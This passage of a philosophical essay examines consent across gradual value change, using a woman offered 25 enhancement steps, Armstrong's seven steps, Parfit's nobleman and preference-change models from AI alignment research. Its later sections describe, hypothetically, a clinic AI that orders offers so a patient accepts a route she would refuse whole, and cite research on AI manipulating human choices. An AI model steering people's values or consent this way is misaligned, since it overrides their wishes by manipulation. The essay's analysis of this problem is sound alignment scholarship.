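These replies rest on Agar's view that people should judge an enhancement by what they value now, even if they would be glad of it afterwards. Davies compares this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. On Cohen's view, we have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even if we could use the stone to make a better one.

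Davies thinks such reasons are real but only *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them. Other reasons may often do so here, because Agar's worry arises only when an enhancement is very powerful, and its benefits may then be very large too. Some people also care less about their relationships than about what they could gain, or don't much like who they are. Davies concludes that Agar has given a serious warning to many people, but not a reason for everyone to refuse.

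This criticism does not undermine Ana's own refusal. She knows what she would gain and lose at the endpoint, and by her own values she would lose too much. She does not need to show that other people should decide as she did.

However, a bias towards existing values would not protect her for long unless it favoured the values she held on a fixed date. If it favoured whatever she valued at the time, then after ten steps she would have a reason to resist being changed back. Gandhi's limit likewise holds only if he measures it from his original reluctance.

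### Surviving the steps and consenting to their sum

In his article for IEET, Danaher separates two senses of identity. Metaphysical identity is what makes someone the same individual over time, and evaluative identity is whatever makes their continued existence worth having. Even if Walker is right that Ana would survive all 25 steps, such a gradual change could preserve her metaphysical identity without preserving much of her evaluative identity.

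*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that supporters of enhancement have trouble showing both that a person could survive a change like uploading and that the person has reason to want it. To show that survival is possible, they usually treat a person as a pattern of psychological or physical features. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if a person is only such a pattern, survival is not what matters. The usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman, however, depend on survival mattering.

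In Ana's case, survival might amount to very little. Judged by attachment alone, each of her conditions keeps 90% of the one before, which is the sort of strong link Danaher had in mind. But after 25 such steps, the last condition keeps only 7% of the first. Someone who compared only neighbouring stages would find nothing wrong.

Survival does matter for Walker's purpose, which is to show that a person could have a right to become posthuman. If Ana is the same person throughout, she is not destroying one person to create another, and others have less reason to stop her. But people have a right to do many things that are bad for them, so her right to take the steps doesn't show that the result is good for her. Nor does it show that she agreed to the result.

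At each step, Ana agrees to exchange her present condition for the next one. She agrees 25 times, but never to exchange condition 0 for condition 25. At the last step she accepts condition 25, but only in preference to condition 24. If she can't go back, condition 0 is no longer an option.

Separate agreements sometimes add up to an agreement to the whole. Someone who orders four courses one at a time has agreed to a four-course dinner, and a driver who pays for a car in 36 instalments agreed to the full price before paying the first. But suppose a patient accepts one drug from her family doctor and another from a specialist. Each is safe alone, but together they cause dangerous bleeding. If nobody warned her about the combination, she agreed to take both drugs but not to that risk. Similarly, a man might give one company his postcode and another his date of birth without agreeing to let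 anyone combine them and work out who he is.

The patient and the man with the postcode didn't know what the combination would do. Ana may know, especially if the clinic has shown her the complete list. A gradualist could argue that she accepted the total by carrying on, since she knew what it was and was free to stop. This would be a good argument if she had never given an opinion on the total, because her behaviour would then be the best evidence of what she thought. But Ana has said she doesn't want it, and agreeing to another 10% doesn't obviously withdraw that refusal. Similarly, a guest who has said he doesn't want to get drunk hasn't changed his mind just because he accepts each glass his host pours, even if he knows how much he is drinking.

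The clinic could easily find out whether she had changed her mind. Before each procedure, it could ask whether she would accept the total change, including the steps still to come, if she were back at the beginning. If she said yes at step ten, that would be genuine consent to the total change, but she would have 35% of her old attachment by then. She refused the same change when the clinic asked her at the start, with all of her attachment intact.

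## Whether the first refusal or the later approval should count

Ana refuses the total change at the start and may well approve of it at the end. Both answers are sincere, so anyone who has to act on her wishes needs a way to choose between them. An AI might try to settle the question without changing her brain, by working out her extrapolated volition. But it would then have to run a chain in its model of her, working out how Ana would choose to change, then how the slightly different Ana would choose to change, and so on. The real Ana would not have agreed to any of these steps, even though each imagined Ana would approve of the next.

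### Armstrong's seven steps

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in the essay *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) why he wouldn't trust such a prediction even about himself. He imagined a sequence of seven Armstrongs:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
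3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 notices that nobody has a clear definition of sentience, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the line between living and non-living things unclear too, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
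6. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything can be beautiful to the right observer, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He concludes that he should destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claimed only that this could happen. In his scenario, each version of a person freely chooses the next for a reason, yet the first would be horrified to meet the last. He argued that people can perhaps trust the person they want to be to do the right things, but not to want to become the right person in turn, especially after several changes. He therefore wanted his "initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict".

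He also gave Armstrong 7 no credit for having started out as him, since torture could probably make him accept any values. One might object that nobody wants to be tortured, while the seven steps follow a path he would want to take. Armstrong answered that once he knew where the path led, he would want to change it, perhaps by deciding not to become more altruistic or not to alter his own motives. The foresighted Gandhi reasons the same way about later pills.

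By Armstrong's rule Ana's refusal should count, because her first and last selves could hardly disagree more.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In a joking exchange in the comments on the essay, cousin_it imagined showing the seven steps to a young AI as an example of how not to extrapolate. Yudkowsky, replying as the AI, asked which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule would forbid it. When cousin_it asked to be made a little smarter in order to answer, Yudkowsky asked for a general rule about which ways of becoming smarter were safe. The serious point was that someone who objects only to the final result has given the AI no way to avoid a different chain that ends just as badly.

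Other commenters tried to find the step where the chain goes wrong. One chose the first, because "more altruistic" is too vague to be a safe instruction, and another chose the last, because only that one is plainly wrong. A better candidate is the change that Armstrong 4 makes. He concludes that sentience can't matter because it has no sharp boundary, which is the same mistake as concluding that a heap is no different from five grains of sand. A dog can be more sentient than a cabbage even if nobody can say where sentience begins. One reader also pointed out that Armstrong 5's decision to value everything worthwhile is circular. Armstrong 5 should have noticed this if each version really were better at thinking than the one before.

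In Armstrong's sequence, particular values are always changed to fit a general principle. The commenter Larks suggested seeking *reflective equilibrium* instead, which means adjusting both the principle and the particular values until they agree. If Armstrong saw that his principle required him to protect rocks from animals, he could then give up the principle. Larks thought this would change a person much less overall, though it could still go wrong.

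These answers work because Armstrong's versions reason badly, but Ana's chain contains no bad reasoning. Every offer involves the same proportional trade, so a rule about single steps has to forbid all 25 or none. A rule that stops her partway must refer back to where she began, as Armstrong's rule does.

### Whether the first self has heard enough

Lukas Gloor went further in his reply, saying that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the result until he had gone through all the arguments. The essay reminded him of a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man makes the same mistake as LaFollette's opponents of abolition. Gloor agreed that the seven steps looked ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each step rather than the outcome. He added that every theory he knew of in population ethics,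 the study of how to value different possible populations, has some very counterintuitive result. A person's shock at a conclusion is therefore weak evidence against it.

In a modern version of the same problem, Ben, at 25, thinks immigrants are dishonest and would be disgusted to learn that he will one day be glad to have one as a son-in-law. He then spends thirty years working alongside immigrants, his opinion changes a little at a time, and at 55 he is delighted with his daughter's choice of husband. Like Ana, Ben rejects an endpoint, reaches it gradually and approves of it afterwards, and Armstrong's rule favours the view he held at 25.

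Gloor's point is a good reason not to let young Ben decide, but it has less force against Ana, whose refusal is already informed. She might still be missing arguments that only a mind ten times as capable could follow. Yudkowsky planned for something like this by treating approval and warnings differently. He thought a distant future self should have a strong power to warn people against something, but a much weaker power to make them do something they can't understand. By that standard, approval from Ana's enhanced self is a poor reason to enhance her, although a credible warning that she would bitterly regret staying as she is might count for more. Yudkowsky also thought that in dealings between humans, Fred settles the matter by saying he has heard the argument and still disagrees.

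People disagree about how much reflection would improve someone who starts with bad values. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a forum essay from 2026, argues that most people, including dictators, would want a world full of flourishing beings if they were wiser and no longer had to struggle to keep power. Some commenters replied that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake and might still endorse it after any amount of thought. Neither side could cite a real case, because nobody has ever worked out what a person would want after such idealized reflection. If the critics are right, even hearing every argument might not change young Ben's mind.

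### The order of the arguments

Gloor assumes that going through all the arguments leads to some definite result. Another commenter, seed, doubted it, saying that a hundred stories about people treating each other badly would make seed care less about others, and that all the evidence for one political theory would sway seed towards it. If so, an AI could get different answers from the same person by presenting the same material in a different order.

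In Ana's case, the answer could depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the AI gives a modelled Ana complete knowledge, then asks whether she wants the clinic's procedure. She refuses because she understands what she would lose. Now suppose the AI first makes the modelled Ana ten times as capable, in the same way the clinic would, then gives her the same knowledge and asks whether she approves. By then only 7% of her original attachment remains, and she says yes. Both modelled versions of Ana know more and think better than the real Ana does.

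In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky calls part of this problem *spread*, which occurs when an extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable or random. He argues that a young AI that meets too much spread should leave the matter alone and ask its programmers. TsviBT similarly suggested, in reply to Armstrong, counting only what a person would want under every reasonable extrapolation. An AI that followed this advice wouldn't act on the endpoint's approval, because at least one reasonable extrapolation ends in a refusal. But it would leave the dispute between Ana's selves unresolved.

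### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a wife who has to choose between her husband's earlier and later wishes. The husband, a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia, expects to inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of her husband as only a later self of the man she is talking to. In middle age he does lose them, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

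The person who received a promise can usually cancel it. An exception might be a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he once asked a friend to keep from him, because addiction impairs his judgment. The nobleman's judgment is unimpaired, but according to Parfit, his wife can still think that she isn't free, because she made the promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists to release her.

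That sense depends on a distinction between two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or still having an old intention. *Continuity* is an unbroken chain of such links. A man who could each day remember the day before has continuity with himself as a boy, even if he has now forgotten his boyhood. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit thinks that where it is very weak, we can reasonably speak of an earlier and a later self. He says that this view of identity makes the wife's conclusion more plausible, not that it proves it.

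Ana keeps her continuity through all 25 steps but loses most of her connectedness to the person who loved those books. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust very close to her fear, in which the narrator dreads being parted from his friends, and dreads even more that he will one day no longer grieve over the parting, which would be "in a real sense the death of ourself". If Ana asked her sister to hold her to her refusal, her sister could reason as the nobleman's wife does. Parfit therefore offers a moral basis for the kind of fence in which a friend refuses to hand back the hostages.

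But Ben could ask for the same promise. Suppose that at 25 he signs a document disinheriting any child who marries an immigrant, and makes his wife swear never to let him revoke it. When he asks her to revoke it thirty years later, hardly anyone would want her to refuse out of loyalty to his younger self. The two cases have the same structure, so the nobleman's example must be persuasive partly because of his ideals and the peasants who stand to gain.

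Parfit's view weakens the first self's claim in another way. He finds it plausible that a promise binds only the self who makes it, just as I can't bind other people by promising on their behalf. Ana's sister may then have a reason to keep her word to the first self, while the later Ana has less reason to keep any promise the first self made. And the more the later Ana is like a different person from the first self, the stranger it seems for the first self to make her decisions.

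### Asking with the device off

Doctors in the Netherlands had to decide which condition a patient should be in when they asked what he wanted. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his brain for deep brain stimulation, which controls symptoms with an electric current. The current let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgment came back but he was bedridden, and they could find no setting that left him both mobile and competent.

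The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that hardly moved, or in a psychiatric ward with mania and reasonable movement. The doctors asked him while he was not receiving stimulation, when they considered him competent. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed there. The philosopher Kraemer has suggested that the patient may have felt more himself while receiving stimulation. But *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is speculation, because it isn't based on anything the patient said.

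The doctors preferred the man's unstimulated choice because he couldn't decide while stimulated, not because that choice came first. Ana is competent at every step. Still, the doctors accepted his clear-headed consent as enough to put him into a state in which he couldn't consent, so it would be odd if Ana's equally clear-headed refusal counted for nothing. Unlike Ana, though, he had the advantage of having already lived in both conditions when he chose.

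Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, consider patients who are competent whether the device is on or off but make different choices in each state, which is nearer to Ana's situation. In their fictional example, Ruth has bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. With it on, she chooses a simple operation that won't remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to face a harder one that might. They recommend offering to ask such patients in both states, and suggest five ways to proceed if the answers differ. Ana's case shows how much depends on the method:

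| What the doctors follow | What Ana gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The choice she makes in her usual state | No at first, yes once she has been enhanced for long enough | The steps change which state is usual |
| Her latest choice | Yes | The answer depends on when they last ask |
| Her earliest choice | No | She has had the least time and information |
| Her choice after reading the reasons she gave in the other state | Probably no change in either state | She has no neutral state from which to compare them |
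| A new offer that she accepts in both states | Perhaps the extra ability without the loss | Such an offer may not exist |

Meier and D'Sa don't choose among them, because the choice depends on disputed ideas about authenticity and the self. They note that under current law a competent patient's earlier decision can't bind that patient later, so giving the earliest choice priority would require a new legal mechanism. The new offer is the most attractive option for Ana because her first self never objected to being cleverer, so her earlier and later selves would agree if the clinic could provide the ability without the loss.

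If it couldn't, the next best thing would be to do for her what the doctors did for the Dutch patient. Suppose the clinic could temporarily reverse all 25 steps. Meier and D'Sa mention a drawback of switching a device off, which is that people never fully return to an earlier condition because they remember what happened in between. For Ana this would be a benefit, because she would have her full attachment back and also know what the endpoint was like, which the first self could only imagine. If she wanted to return to the endpoint, her original refusal was probably a failure of imagination. If she was relieved to be back, it would be very hard to dismiss her refusal as ignorance. The method isn't neutral, though, because either way she would be judging with the first self's attachments.

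Such a check requires a change that the person can control, not just one that wears off. Pugh (2019) draws this distinction in *No going back?*. A cold is temporary, but nobody can choose when it ends. A patient with a stimulator can keep deciding whether to continue, which Pugh considers an important benefit for autonomy, though some effects may become permanent after years of use. Even with a reliable switch, the Ana at step 25 might see no reason to turn it off, and nobody could make her do so if she were competent, as Meier and D'Sa say of patients with stimulators.

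### Approval that the treatment produces

Without that check, the clinic would have only Ana's word that she is happy at the endpoint. Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, explain why such reports may tell us very little. They imagine psychologists who randomly divide undergraduates into two groups and let a vampire bite everyone in one group. Before the experiment, only a few students in that group liked the idea of becoming vampires. Afterwards, everyone in the group reports a richer life and a new sense of meaning, and nobody wants to go back. The other group's preferences stay the same.

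The experiment shows that the bite caused the approval, but not whether it revealed a wish the students had always had or replaced their human preferences with a vampire's. Both explanations predict the same answers on the questionnaire. Researchers who compare people before and after a treatment normally assume that their underlying preferences stay the same, and that assumption fails here. Paul and Healy write that, in effect, the psychologists might as well have pushed the students out of a side door and brought in a new group.

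The change does not have to be sudden. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) counts gradual changes, such as those between the ages of ten and thirty, among its examples of transformation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses the same difficulty for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may accept the nudge afterwards only because of that change. This makes it difficult to rely on the natural test of a nudge, which is whether the person later accepts it.

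Unanimous approval might even be a bad sign. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one argument was that if trillions of different moral starting points all led to a thousand results, the outcome would depend more on the process than on the people. The commenter gjm replied that a good process could also have far fewer acceptable results than starting points. Both points are right in principle, so we have to look at how the process works. The clinic's procedure cuts a person's attachments to 7% whether their family is loving or cruel, so Ana's resulting contentment is not a response to anything about her family.

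Paul and Healy's argument shows that "she was wrong to refuse" doesn't follow from "she is glad now". It doesn't show that later approval is always worthless. Ben at 55 is also happy with what he has become, and his answers to a questionnaire would look no different from a vampire's. To judge whether the first self was wrong, someone has to know why the later self is glad.

### Giving every self a share

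Perhaps neither the first refusal nor the later approval should automatically decide the matter. Pettigrew wrote the book *Choosing for Changing Selves* after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He preferred his life without one, but expected to prefer being a parent if he adopted. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses several ways of handling such choices.

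One way to decide between the refusal and the approval is to look for a deeper preference that never changes. A woman who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. Similarly, someone could say that Ana has only ever wanted an absorbing life, which books provide at first and something more complex provides later. But she would reject that description of her love for her family, and Pettigrew doubts that there is always a constant preference to find. Another way is to ask which preferences the person would prefer to have, but that doesn't help if the answer changes too. Ana at first wants to be someone who loves her books, but by the end she is probably happy to be someone who doesn't.

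Pettigrew's own approach treats a person as a group of successive selves who have to decide together. Whichever self is making the decision uses a weighted average of the values that past, present and future selves give to each outcome. For each outcome, he counts the future selves who would exist if it came about. Suppose Ana and all her past selves value staying as she is at 10 and the endpoint at 2. If she stays, her future selves agree, so staying scores 10. Let *w* be the combined weight of the selves who refuse, and *E* the value that the enhanced selves give their own condition. Leaving out the selves in between, the endpoint scores

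2*w* + *E*(1 − *w*).

| Weight of the selves who refuse | Endpoint's score if *E* = 10 | Endpoint's score if *E* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 |
| 75% | 4 | 6.5 |

If the enhanced Ana values her life exactly as much as Ana now values hers, staying scores higher as long as the first self has any weight. If she values it twice as much, the endpoint scores higher unless the selves who refuse have more than about 56% of the weight. To use the method, someone has to choose the weights and decide whether a mind ten times as capable gets more out of life or just has higher standards. I can't see how Ana could settle either without already having a view on whose opinion matters more.

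The approach does have one clear advantage in a chain. An ordinary Ana at step ten considers only what she wants now. If she followed Pettigrew, she would still have to give some weight to the self who refused, so the refusal would keep some influence as her attachment faded, but it wouldn't bind her completely. Pettigrew objects to resolute choice because a plan made early enough could cover a whole life, and he doesn't see why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

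*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights as a serious difficulty for an AI that tries to serve someone over many years. It also raises the concern that averaging treats a person as a collection of moments and ignores the practical unity of a life. Ana's refusal seems to be about that unity. She is saying that she doesn't want her life to go that way, rather than giving one of many judgments of how good the endpoint would be.

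### Telling growth from drift

Most people would say that Ben has grown and Ana has drifted. If a test could tell growth from drift, nobody would need a rule that always favours the earlier self or always favours the later one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish people who change their minds because they have learned or reasoned something from those whose values change. When people have only learned something, an AI can aim at what they would want if they were better informed. Ben's change seems to come from learning, because he found out that immigrants were no less honest than anyone else. Ana's seems not to, because the procedure would weaken her attachment to her books whatever she learned. The clinic could check by giving a woman like her only the extra ability. If that woman still loved her books, greater understanding couldn't explain why Ana had stopped. But prejudice doesn't always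 rest on a false belief. Suppose Ben had always known that immigrants were honest but disliked them anyway, until years of familiarity wore the dislike away. He would have learned nothing that mattered, and his change would count as drift.

Carinthium, another of Armstrong's commenters, proposed that the AI simulate a debate between the first self and the last, and count the last self's values only if the first self ended up convinced. Other commenters asked how the AI would stop a much cleverer self from winning by manipulation. Carinthium suggested forbidding any method that the other side would consider unfair if it had all the facts, but khafra replied that working out which facts are morally relevant is most of the original problem. Even with fair rules, the result is questionable, because Ana presumably stays unconvinced, as she should, but young Ben might well do the same. Carinthium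 accepted that a racist's extrapolated volition might really remain racist, but most people would take that as a reason to reject the test.

The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose contrast between aspiration and adventure Blackford uses, suggests asking what the earlier self was trying to do. Someone who aspires to love classical music can't yet hear what is so good about it, but knows their taste is incomplete and is working to improve it. If the change succeeds, the later self can claim to be what the earlier one was trying to become. Ana wanted ability and never indifference, so her loss of attachment isn't aspiration. Unfortunately, Ben's change isn't aspiration either, because he wasn't trying to change. It would count only if he had been ashamed of his prejudice and had tried to overcome it. Armstrong 1 does sincerely aspire to be better, and each of his successors aspires to the next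 change. Aspiration shows that a person wanted to change in some direction, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still be moving in that direction several steps later.

Nora Ammann separates legitimate from illegitimate value change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on her work and argue that a good AI assistant lets a person's values develop through acceptable kinds of exploration, reflection, deliberate choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This approach usefully focuses on how a change came about rather than on its result, and it allows that drift can be harmless. Ben's years at work look perfectly legitimate. But if the army had ordered him into a unit with immigrants and he had lost his prejudice there, the change would have come from an order he had no power to refuse, yet nobody would want to reverse it.

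In Ana's case, it is hard to say what "legitimate" means. The chain was legitimate in the sense that nobody lied to her or forced her, and she could have stopped at any step. But the procedure acted directly on her attachment without giving her any reason to care less, so in another sense it wasn't. Another test is whether she could notice the change and correct it. She could, but she wanted to less with every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious where to draw the line, and a line would be most useful in cases like Ana's.

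A more promising test is whether the later self can identify a mistake the earlier one made. At 55, Ben can say that he used to judge people by stories he had heard, or that he treated unfamiliarity as a fault. Young Ben might not accept this, but other people can check whether it is true. The last Ana can't point to a mistake like that. She no longer cares much about her books, but she doesn't think she was wrong about what was in them. The test has to apply to the whole change, not just to each step, and someone other than the later self should do the checking, because Armstrong 4 also believed he had found a mistake, and a woman ten times as clever as Ana could probably invent a convincing one.

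Even this test helps little when the only change is in what a person loves. Suppose Pettigrew's prospective parent adopts and comes to adore the child. They needn't think they were mistaken to love their old life, and nobody would call their new love a corruption. Ana's change is similar, except that her love fades instead of growing. If she can't identify any mistake in her earlier view after the last step, her approval gives the clinic no reason to set aside her refusal before the first. But that doesn't mean the last Ana is mistaken about her own life. If someone proposed to restore her old attachments against her will because she had once refused to lose them, she could object with much the same right as the woman who turned the clinic down.

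## When an AI chooses the order of the offers

So far the clinic has made Ana the same offer 25 times. An AI that could predict her answers could choose different offers and order them so that she would accept every one. Her agreement to each step would then be much weaker evidence of what she wants.

### Searching for a route she will accept

Suppose the clinic's AI has the task of getting Ana to the endpoint, and can offer either of two smaller procedures beforehand. One sharpens her memory. The other gives her a calmer temperament, so that the thought of losing things upsets her less. The AI predicts these answers:

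```
Start → endpoint                        refuses
Start → sharper memory → endpoint       accepts, then refuses
Start → calmer temperament → endpoint   accepts, then accepts
```

A sharper memory makes Ana remember more vividly why she loves her family and refuse the endpoint more firmly, while a calmer temperament stops her from dreading it. The AI can therefore steer her toward the endpoint by offering the calmer temperament first, even if the clinic describes every procedure truthfully and she answers sincerely each time.

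A longer menu would not make the search much harder. Ten procedures can be offered in 3,628,800 orders, but if Ana's answers depend only on which ones she has already had, only 1,024 combinations of past procedures matter. The AI could find every route she would accept by predicting 5,120 answers. If each prediction were right 95% of the time, a ten-step route would go entirely as predicted only about 60% of the time, but after a refusal the AI could look for another route that starts from the procedures she had already had.

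To see what the search does to the value of her consent, imagine two kinds of patient. Willing patients would welcome the endpoint if they thought it through, and have a 50% chance of accepting every step of a route picked at random. Unwilling patients have a 1% chance. The table shows how often the AI would find a route that a patient accepts throughout. (The figures are invented, and they treat the routes as independent. Real routes would overlap, so the effect would probably be weaker.)

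| Routes the AI checks | Willing patients | Unwilling patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

If the clinic picks one route at random and the patient accepts all of it, she is probably willing. But the clinic learns almost nothing from her acceptance if the AI has checked 1,000 routes, because an unwilling patient would have accepted too. Giving Ana the complete list of steps in advance would still help her predict where she would end up, but it wouldn't show her that the AI had discarded hundreds of other routes because she would have refused them.

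Researchers have already used a similar method on people in simple games. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) describes work by Amir Dezfouli, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, and colleagues. They trained a neural network to play three games as people do, then trained a second network to manipulate the first, since practising on real people would have taken much longer. The second network could then steer real players' choices too. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, propose a way to audit systems for this kind of steering, which they think was previously undetectable in practice. Dezfouli's players were only making choices in a game, though, which is very different from making a decision about one's own mind or changing what one cares about.

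### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical model of an AI that can change the person it serves. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI acts step by step and collects a score, called a reward, for each action. The standard model has one fixed rule for scoring. Theirs, the *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, lets the rule change, and has five parts:

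- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which cover anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give that step.

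One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues count an AI as influencing someone if that person's cognitive states would probably have developed differently if the AI had done nothing. They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Ana's case is normatively ambiguous because her first and last selves disagree about the endpoint.

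Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to each step at which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him the material. Bob the believer gives −100 and 100. Over three steps, the result depends on whose scores the AI adds up:

| Whose preferences count | Leave him alone | Show him the material every time | The AI's best choice |
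|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob's | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | 30 | 100 | Convert him |
| Final Bob's | 30 | 300 | Convert him |

Under the current-preferences objective, the AI loses 100 points by converting Bob, then earns 100 at each later step because he now likes what it shows him. Under the final-preferences objective, conversion is worthwhile even in a single step, because Bob gives the score after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that both objectives resemble existing practice. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time follow people's preferences at each moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to following final preferences, since people rate an answer after reading it.

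Counting only Bob's initial preferences protects him, and would protect Ana too. But it would harm Ben, who was prejudiced at 25, because an AI that served his preferences at that age would have a reason to keep him away from the colleagues who changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also show that serving someone's initial preferences can mean changing those preferences. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

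### Combining preferences, or avoiding influence

Another option is to require the person's possible selves to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing only policies that every reachable self considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing, and then choosing one that no other allowed policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another. Under this rule the AI leaves Bob alone, because ordinary Bob would object to anything else. Ana might get more from the rule, because her first self prefers a few steps to none and her later selves presumably do too. An AI could then take her part of the way if it could be relied on to stop. It couldn't take her to the endpoint, because her first self refuses that. The main drawback is that when the selves disagree enough, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

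Carroll and colleagues also consider judging everything by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. This seems to work well for Ben and Ana. Ben would have lost his prejudice anyway, so the AI has no reason to stop him, and Ana would have gone on loving her books if nobody had offered her the procedure. But if the clinic's human staff would have made the same 25 offers, Ana's "natural" preferences are the ones she has at the endpoint, and the rule no longer protects her. It doesn't help Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition. A stricter version forbids the AI to alter the natural course of someone's preferences at all, which also prevents it from improving them.

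One could instead pick a single self as the correct judge. Carroll and colleagues include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition among these approaches, but someone must still decide which of Ana's selves to extrapolate from.

Planning only a short way ahead can keep the AI from changing a person. Over two steps, converting Bob would earn 0 points under the current-preferences objective and leaving him alone would earn 20, so the AI would leave him alone. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with two cognitive states and no way back, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average reward could be higher after it than without it. Short planning also causes problems. Sensational headlines get clicks today but make readers distrust the site later, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores that distrust. In Ana's four-state case, an AI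 that looked only one offer ahead would rate the memory and the temperament equally, since she accepts both, and could still send her towards the endpoint by chance.

The case of Diana raises the most serious difficulty. She is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants the AI to nudge her again. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Any formula that uses only those scores must treat the two alike, so one that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also leaves Diana on the sofa. An AI would need more information to treat them differently, such as whether deception caused the change or whether the person had a good reason for it.

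These are tiny invented cases, and Carroll and colleagues use them only to prove that each objective can fail. They also assume that the AI already knows every cognitive state a person could reach and what would lead there. In practice the AI would have to learn this, but they argue that the choice between objectives would remain even if it did.

### What later work has added

*Constructive Alignment* objects that if doing nothing always satisfies a rule, that rule would probably recommend doing nothing in most real cases. It still treats preferences as changing, but divides them into layers, from passing wants to lasting values, and tracks a person's beliefs separately. It also separates what the AI does from how its designers have set up the interaction. For Ana, this means that the clinic's managers are responsible for some of the influence even if the AI picks every offer, because they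 decided that it could make another offer after a refusal and that she would see one procedure at a time. The paper also proposes limits on influence, one of which depends on whether the person's final self approves of what happened, a test that Ana's endpoint would easily pass.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the opposite danger, an assistant that holds people back. Each simulated person has an assistant that estimates their values. The estimate moves towards the person's real values at a rate λ, so it is always a little out of date. The assistant pulls the person towards this estimate with strength α, while changing circumstances keep shifting the values that would serve the person best. If those values move at a steady speed, the model's equations imply that the assistant multiplies the person's lag behind them by 1 + α/λ.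 When the pull is twice the learning rate, people fall three times as far behind as they would without it. The model assumes this pull rather than finding it in real people, and it measures success by how well people fit their circumstances. It does show how an assistant could hold a person back unintentionally, by acting on an outdated estimate of their values.

### Steering on purpose and steering by accident

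The clinic's AI in the four-state case had a target outcome. Dezfouli and colleagues likewise trained their second network to elicit particular choices. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate steering in a randomised experiment with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. Their paper, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, concludes that people are vulnerable to it.

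But an AI could make Ana the same offers in the same order without aiming at the endpoint. Suppose the clinic trains it by giving it one point for every offer a patient accepts. If it offers Ana the sharper memory and then the endpoint, she accepts only the memory and it earns one point. If it offers the calmer temperament first, she accepts both and it earns two. Over many patients, training would favour offering the calmer temperament first, even though nobody at the clinic had chosen to make people less worried about losing what they love and the AI's instructions contained no hidden plan to do so.

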